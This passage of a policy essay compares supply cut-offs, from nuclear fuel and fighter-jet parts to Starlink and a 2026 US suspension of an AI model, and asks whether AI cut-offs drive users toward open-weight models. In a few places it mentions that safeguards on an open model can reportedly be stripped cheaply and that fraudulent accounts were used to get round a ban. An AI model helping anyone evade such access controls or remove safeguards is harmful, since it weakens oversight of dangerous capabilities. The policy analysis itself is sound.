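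An exemption for safety parts weakens sanctions, because nearly every part of an airliner affects safety. New brakes protect passengers, but they also keep the aircraft earning money for a sanctioned airline. Warnings about newly discovered defects are easier to justify, because they let the airline ground a dangerous aircraft without helping it make repairs. An AI supplier that had to cut off a hospital could likewise refuse it new models but still tell it about faults in the one it has.

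### The pause in American support for Ukraine

Iran and Russia could keep using what they already had, but Ukraine had nothing similar to fall back on when the United States stopped sharing intelligence in March 2025. On 3 March, three days after an angry White House meeting with President Volodymyr Zelensky, President Trump paused military aid. On 5 March the CIA's director confirmed that intelligence sharing had stopped too. The satellite company Maxar then said Ukraine had lost access to the images it had been getting through a US government programme.

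The pause in intelligence sharing affected Ukraine sooner than the pause in weapons deliveries. Weapons take weeks to arrive and Ukraine had stocks, so an eight-day gap in deliveries changed little at the front. Intelligence about Russian movements goes out of date quickly, and Ukrainian officers told journalists that they had trouble finding targets for long-range weapons and had less warning of attacks. France offered some intelligence of its own, but no European country could replace the American satellites in a week.

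During those days, Russian troops advanced rapidly in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had held since August 2024. On 13 March Moscow announced that it had retaken Sudzha, the main town there. The pause probably helped the Russians, but they had also been attacking Ukraine's supply road for weeks and had prepared a surprise assault through a disused gas pipeline.

The coercion appears to have worked. On 4 March Zelensky called the White House meeting "regrettable" and said he was ready to work under Trump's leadership. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored the weapons and the intelligence the same day. Complying was easy for Ukraine because it knew Russia might refuse the ceasefire, as Russia then did. A demand to give up territory would have been a much harder test.

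### Switching off Russia's Starlink terminals

Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since 2022. By early 2024, Ukrainian intelligence was reporting that Russian troops used it too, with terminals bought through third countries. In late January 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX to act after finding terminals on Russian attack drones.

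SpaceX first stopped terminals from working above a set speed, a measure aimed at drones. Ukraine then drew up a list of approved terminals, and in the first week of February SpaceX blocked all others in the country. Russian military bloggers reported outages along the front almost immediately. The cut-off took a few days to carry out, after a decision that had taken two years.

The cutoff denied Russian units Starlink without demanding anything in return. They turned to radio links, cables and Russian satellites, which were slower or harder to set up. Some reportedly tried to get Ukrainians to register terminals for them. AFP, using data from the Institute for the Study of War, calculated that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. The institute thought the loss of Starlink had probably helped. Moscow had also begun slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its own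 soldiers used, so the gains can't all be attributed to the loss of Starlink.

The approved list made the cut-off fairly precise. Some Ukrainian soldiers with privately bought terminals lost service until they registered, but most of the army stayed online. In June the US government used a similar list to give selected organisations access to Mythos 5. SpaceX had an easier task than Anthropic, because it can identify and locate each terminal, and the Ukrainian army knew which ones belonged to its units.

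Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had ordered Starlink coverage cut over parts of southern Ukraine during the country's 2022 counteroffensive. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk interrupted an army's communications during an attack. The Pentagon later feared that Anthropic might cause a similar disruption.

### How the cases compare

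| Case | What the supplier withdrew or threatened | How soon it hurt | Who replaced it | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Threatened a reactor loan and nuclear cooperation | Before any cut-off | Nobody; the main suppliers cooperated | Yes, though some work continued |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 and 1988 | Threatened fuel and nuclear cooperation | Before any fuel cut-off | Nobody | Yes, but only with repeated inspections |
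| India's Tarapur plant, from 1975 | Delayed, then ended fuel deliveries | Years | France, China, then Russia | No |
| Iran's F-14s, from 1979 | Parts, technicians and upgrades | Months to years | Smugglers and Iranian workshops | No |
| Russian airlines, from 2022 | Parts, repairs and technical support | Months to years | Middlemen and stripped aircraft | No |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | Weapons and intelligence | Days, for intelligence | Allies, in small part | Yes, within eight days |
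| Russian Starlink users, February 2026 | Satellite internet | Hours | Radio links, cables and other satellites | Not the aim; they fought less effectively |

Speed alone does not explain the results. South Korea and Taiwan gave way over fuel and reactors, which a supplier can withdraw only slowly. Like Ukraine, they depended on the United States for their defence, while Iran and Russia did not. That dependence may matter more than speed, even though a supplier could conclude from the last two rows that it needs a faster way to withdraw service.

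### The threats that nobody had to carry out

The table also over-represents failures. Iran's F-14s and Russia's airlines are famous because the cut-offs went on for years. When a government gives way after a private warning, service is never cut off and reporters have little to cover. We know what happened in Seoul because American officials wrote it down and archivists later released the papers. Park's own papers may no longer exist.

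Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studies nuclear weapons programmes using data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of US sanctions. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, imposed sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way, but countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start one. The countries that still started programmes were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, so the United States was imposing sanctions on the governments least likely to give in.

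Nooruddin (2002) found the same pattern in economic sanctions generally. The unmeasured factors that made sanctions more likely also made them less likely to succeed. A study of only imposed sanctions will therefore underestimate how effective sanctions are.

An invented example shows how far off such a study can be. Suppose 100 governments consider building a bomb, and 40 would drop the idea without being threatened. The threat of a cut-off deters 40 of the other 60. The supplier cuts off the remaining 20, and two of them give in.

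| What an observer counts | Apparent success |
|---|---|
| Only the governments that the supplier cut off | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Every government that ended up without a bomb | 82 of 100, or 82% |
| Governments that stopped because of the threat or the cut-off | 42 of 60, or 70% |

The second row is as wrong as the first. It counts the 40 governments that never needed a threat as successes of the threat, a mistake that supporters of sanctions can easily make. To get the third row, a researcher has to estimate what each government would have done without the threat, and the evidence for that is usually thin. Japan, for example, depends on imported uranium, but most Japanese people also oppose nuclear weapons and the United States has promised to defend the country.

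*Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller's doctoral thesis, adds an exception that fits Taiwan. A credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the supplier and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. This should work best the first time, because once governments expect the threat, those that go ahead with a programme have already decided they can bear the consequences.

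For a threat to work, the target must also believe that complying will bring relief. South African leaders doubted that giving up their weapons would end sanctions, because other countries were also punishing them for apartheid. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has made its own promises of relief less credible. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran although Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement.

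### What AI services share with the successes

The supplier of a hosted AI model can cut off access quickly, which is what made Starlink and American intelligence such powerful levers. It can also see at least some of what users do, as the inspectors in Taiwan could. A copy of a model in a closed network is more like an F-14, because the user can keep it after the supplier leaves.

The hope of a better product gives AI suppliers some of the influence that the Kori-2 reactor gave Washington. South Korea gave up its plutonium plant partly to get Kori-2, which it did not have yet, and an AI customer may accept limits to get the next model. But Washington had that much influence because Seoul could not buy a reactor elsewhere on easier terms. Canada attached similar conditions to its own reactor, and France was willing to let its sale of the plutonium plant fall through. AI suppliers have no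 such agreement. When Fable 5 went offline in June, customers could turn to OpenAI or Moonshot, which had no reason to refuse them.

AI suppliers are also worse at making clear what a customer must do to get service back. Ukraine knew on 11 March what it had to accept to get its intelligence back. When the US government restored Fable 5, other AI companies could not tell which of Anthropic's promises had satisfied the government. A supplier or government that wants its next threat to work could publish the conditions for restoring service before it cuts anyone off, and then keep to them.

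Nobody can yet say how often AI suppliers' threats succeed, because the companies mostly publish the cases in which they banned someone. They could also report how many warnings they send, how many customers change what they are doing, and how many leave. If 1,000 customers received a warning and 900 complied, a record of the 100 bans would leave out every case in which the threat worked.

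## Do cut-offs drive users to systems that no one can withdraw?

When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, customers who switched to another American hosted model could still lose access under a new American order, while those who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it themselves could not. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who thinks unilateral control may give Washington more leverage now but encourage its allies to depend less on American AI later. A stronger version of this worry is that every cut-off, or even the fear of one, moves users to open-weight or domestic systems. Each cut-off would then leave fewer users whom the next one could affect, and nobody could correct or monitor the systems the others had moved to.

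Cut-offs drive users to systems that no one can withdraw only if users change what they run, not just what they say, and do so because of the cut-off. They also have to move to a copy on their own machines. A French hospital that moves to a hosted French model escapes an order from Washington, but its new supplier and the French government can still stop the model.

### What governments announced

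France gave the clearest official response. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said public servants would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral, and cited the Anthropic restrictions as proof that France could not rely on foreign partners, according to SUN MEDIA's *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026). France's domestic intelligence agency has also chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American firm Palantir. But ChapsVision uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Mistral, so an American order could still affect its products.

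Other moves began before June. Nolan notes that the European Parliament had already replaced Google with a French search engine, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* that Mistral raised €3 billion in September. The company was reportedly in talks over a similar sum four days after the suspension, so those talks probably began before the suspension. The funding also reflects what investors expect customers to buy rather than what customers have bought.

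### European companies kept their American suppliers

At a conference in Paris during the suspension, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Marchandon's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* reports that Orange wanted Europe to have an AI service "that will never be switched off on a whim". But Siemens's Cedrik Neike warned against confusing sovereignty with self-sufficiency, and Renault said it was not yet using the Chinese model DeepSeek in a meaningful way.

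In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. This is an expert's judgement, made too soon after the shutdown for many contracts to have changed. The article's examples are even weaker evidence, because Thales and Telefónica signed their cloud agreements with Google in May, before the shutdown.

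Using several models started mainly as a way to save money. Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova explain in Respublica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum* that a program can send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The same program can switch suppliers when a model becomes unavailable. This doesn't help much against a cut-off by the US government if the backup model is also American.

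A backup can weaken a supplier's leverage even if the customer never leaves. Suppose the hospital keeps paying the same amount for its American model but also tests an open-weight one every month. A cut-off that would once have left it without a model for four months would now disrupt it for only an afternoon. The supplier loses leverage but not much oversight, because it can still monitor and correct the model that the hospital uses every day. Fortune (2026) argued in July that customers had learned from the suspension to keep a fallback. This seems the most plausible damage the suspension did, though it would not show up in sales figures.

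Customers' fear of a cut-off can also change what suppliers offer. The IT company Capgemini told Reuters that most AI providers were adapting their products to offer more than remote access because they could not afford to lose the European market. A supplier that delivers a copy to run in the customer's own data centre may keep the customer but give up the ability to cut off access.

### Securing access by contract

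Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build a rival to Fable 5 and should stop trying. He thinks it should instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* contrasts this with the view of Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own models because America can turn off American models at any time.

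Röttger is right about how far behind Europe is. Allison and Rugova write that Europe has just under 5% of the world's large clusters of AI chips, against about 74% for the United States, and that its companies pay roughly twice as much for electricity. A contract would also keep European users on models that somebody can still correct.

But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the US government regardless of what it had promised customers. Europe would need a promise from the US government itself. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" that month, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). After the models returned, the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw them again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out. Europe would therefore have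 to rely mainly on the trade threat, and be willing to carry it out while its hospitals and companies waited for their models to come back.

The two approaches are compatible, since a government with a tolerable substitute can bargain harder. An agreement might also be easier to reach if it required only notice. Ninety days' warning before any cut-off, except in emergencies, would give users time to switch systems without making Washington give up the power to cut them off.

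### What happened when Fable 5 came back

The best purchasing data come from Vercel, an American company whose gateway passes requests from applications to models from many developers. Customers can switch models by editing one line of code, so any reaction to the suspension should have appeared quickly in Vercel's data.

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5's daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July, but that nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Vercel concludes that "the customers were different", but this share doesn't show that the original customers left. If 1,000 teams tried Fable 5 in June and 10,000 used it in July, the returning tenth could include all the original teams. If only 4,000 used it in July, 600 of the original teams had not returned. New customers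 would have outnumbered old ones anyway, because the model had been on sale for only four days before the suspension.

Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway rose from 61% in June to 65% in July. Open-weight models grew much faster by volume:

| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| 22 August | 62% | Not reported |

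The monthly figures come from Vercel's August report and its predecessor, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The August figure comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. On 24 June, twelve days into the suspension, the open-weight share was 28.4%, about the month's average. Most of the later growth came after Fable 5 had returned. That growth could still be a delayed reaction, since some companies may have needed those weeks to test a replacement.

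However, the details suggest that users switched because of price. DeepSeek took most of its new share in July from Google, whose models nobody had suspended, and its cheapest model cost about a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. OpenAI's customers were also moving to its cheapest model. Two strong open-weight models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in June and July.

Vercel's open-weight figures also count only models that four Chinese developers run on their own services. A customer who uses DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's own service can lose access as suddenly as Fable 5's customers did, although another company could then offer the same weights.

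### When American suppliers left China

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its programming interface from 9 July. It had never officially sold the service there, but many developers used it through workarounds. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered these developers free usage and help switching to their models. Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to business customers in China.

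OpenAI has not published its Chinese traffic before and after the block, but Baidu has published figures for its Ernie models. Daily calls to them rose from about 50 million in December 2023 to 200 million in April 2024, 600 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Growth was about 40% a month until April and roughly a third a month afterwards, with no visible jump after the block. Baidu had also made two of its models free in May, during a price war. One company's traffic can't rule out an effect, but it suggests that Chinese developers were already switching to Chinese models or starting out on them.

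Anthropic went further in September 2025 and barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from China and other unsupported countries, wherever they operated. Zhipu responded with free usage and a coding plan at about a seventh of Claude's price. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from over $5 billion in August to about $9 billion by the end of the year, so the total doesn't show where the banned customers went.

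Some users stayed despite the block. Anthropic later traced fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which shows that a block can leave users dependent on a service while making them harder to identify. That may be worse for oversight than losing those users.

### Huawei's phones without Google

The Huawei case has better market figures. In May 2019 the US government restricted American exports to the company, and Google stopped licensing its app store, maps and other services for new Huawei phones. Existing phones kept them. Huawei could keep using the core of Android because it is open-source, much as someone who has downloaded a model can keep using its weights. But its new phones lacked the services that had made Huawei phones attractive to buyers abroad.

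European buyers reacted to the cut-off before Huawei had released a phone without Google. The market research firm Canalys put Huawei's share of European shipments at 22.4% in the second quarter of 2018 and 18.8% a year later, while Samsung's share rose from 33.9% to 40.6%. These buyers were afraid of losing Google, so they moved to another phone that had it, and Google lost no control over them.

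In China, where most people did not use Google's services, Huawei's market share rose from about 27% in 2018 to 38% in 2019. That more than made up for the loss abroad, and Huawei's worldwide shipments grew from 206 million phones to 241 million. Shipments fell to about 35 million in 2021, but by then the US government had also restricted Huawei's supply of chips and Huawei had sold its Honor brand, so the loss of Google's services explains only part of the collapse.

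Huawei itself did leave Android. It put its own operating system, HarmonyOS, on phones in 2021, and by early 2024 phones running it made up 17% of sales in China, slightly more than Apple's share, according to Counterpoint Research. In October 2024 Huawei launched a version that no longer runs Android apps. The cut-off led a large manufacturer with a protected home market to build a replacement, which took about five years, while ordinary customers went wherever the service was still available. Few AI users are in a position like Huawei's, though a national government might be.

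### Cheap and nearly as good

Chinese models also gained on the OpenRouter marketplace. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine most-used models were Chinese. Those six handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models handled 19 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models had by then led for thirty weeks in a row, so their lead began in late April, more than six weeks before the suspension. By mid-July, Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens that American companies sent through the marketplace, according to Fortune (2026), although American companies had less reason than foreign ones to fear an order directed at foreigners.

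OpenRouter's data leaves out use through developers' own services, the big clouds and private servers, and the marketplace attracts people who compare prices. American models also do better on expensive work. In writing software, the marketplace's largest category of spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the money and Kimi K3.1 Pro took 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

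American companies gave Congress similar reasons for choosing Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China concluded in November that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. Their Republican chairmen opened the investigation in April, so the trend already worried them before Fable 5 was suspended. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families.

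A company that wants to retrain a model on its own data also has a reason to hold the weights, so customisation and control overlap. But the chairmen want Americans to stop using these models, so they had no motive to play down Chinese influence and emphasise price. If, as they also say, Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, some of the price advantage may not last.

How much a customer loses by switching depends on the performance gap. In August, Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) put the best open-weight model about six months behind on a broad index of benchmarks. The venture investor Tunguz wrote that the most popular models on OpenRouter offered 77% of the best available quality for a fortieth of Fable 5's price. Scores like these are a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. The hospital might notice no difference in its discharge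 letters, while a team looking for obscure software flaws might find the cheaper model useless.

The gap is smaller in some dangerous skills. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

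Price and quality probably explain most of the movement to systems that no one can withdraw, and cut-offs a small part. This weakens the case against cutting users off, but it also makes cut-offs a less reliable means of control. Even a supplier that never cut anyone off would lose much of its control over customers whose work a cheap model can do.

### What anyone can still withhold

A developer can't retract weights that people have already downloaded, and if it added a licence check to the software that runs them, anyone with a copy could remove the check. Copies are also hard to find, because fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the file, so it no longer matches the original's digital fingerprint. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the model.

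The House committees say a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks in September and October in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a private copy, no supplier could have cut off access by closing an account.

Hosting companies keep some control because the largest models need more chips than most users own. A government could order the cloud companies under its authority to stop running a model, and customers would have to find a host elsewhere or buy their own machines. Such an order works best against large, openly declared services. A host that rents out bare machines may not know which model a customer has loaded, especially if the customer has renamed it.

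The developer still controls only the next version. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing weights. A European company that adopted Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington could therefore need Beijing's permission to upgrade, though it would keep the models it already had. DoorDash told the committees it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could replace most of the others almost immediately.

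Governments can also pressure users. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such rules affect companies that obey the law, which are not the users it is most important to stop.

### The usage data that would settle it

Vercel, OpenRouter and the large clouds could separate the effect of a cut-off from the effect of price by tracking the same customers over time and recording where they are based. American and European customers saw the same new models at the same prices, but the June order was aimed at foreigners. Suppose open-weight models rose from 20% to 36% of American companies' use between May and September, and from 20% to 40% of European companies' use. The four-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much fear of a foreign government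 added to the European rise. The estimate would leave out any fear both groups shared, since American customers lost Fable 5 too.

To cover that, the researchers could make a second comparison, between European companies of similar size that used Fable 5 during its first four days and those that used only OpenAI's models. If the Fable 5 users moved much more of their work to open-weight models by the end of the year, losing the service probably caused it. The records should distinguish open-weight models run on the developer's service from those run on the customer's own machines, because only the latter can't be withdrawn. They should also include small test runs, which would reveal companies preparing a backup they hadn't yet needed.

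Private copies would still be missing. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so no sales record shows their use. Researchers would have to ask companies which models they run and when they decided to adopt them. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. If the rule also required the date of adoption, the disclosures would show how many companies had switched before June 2026. European governments would have to ask their own companies the same questions to find out whether the suspension drove away foreign customers.
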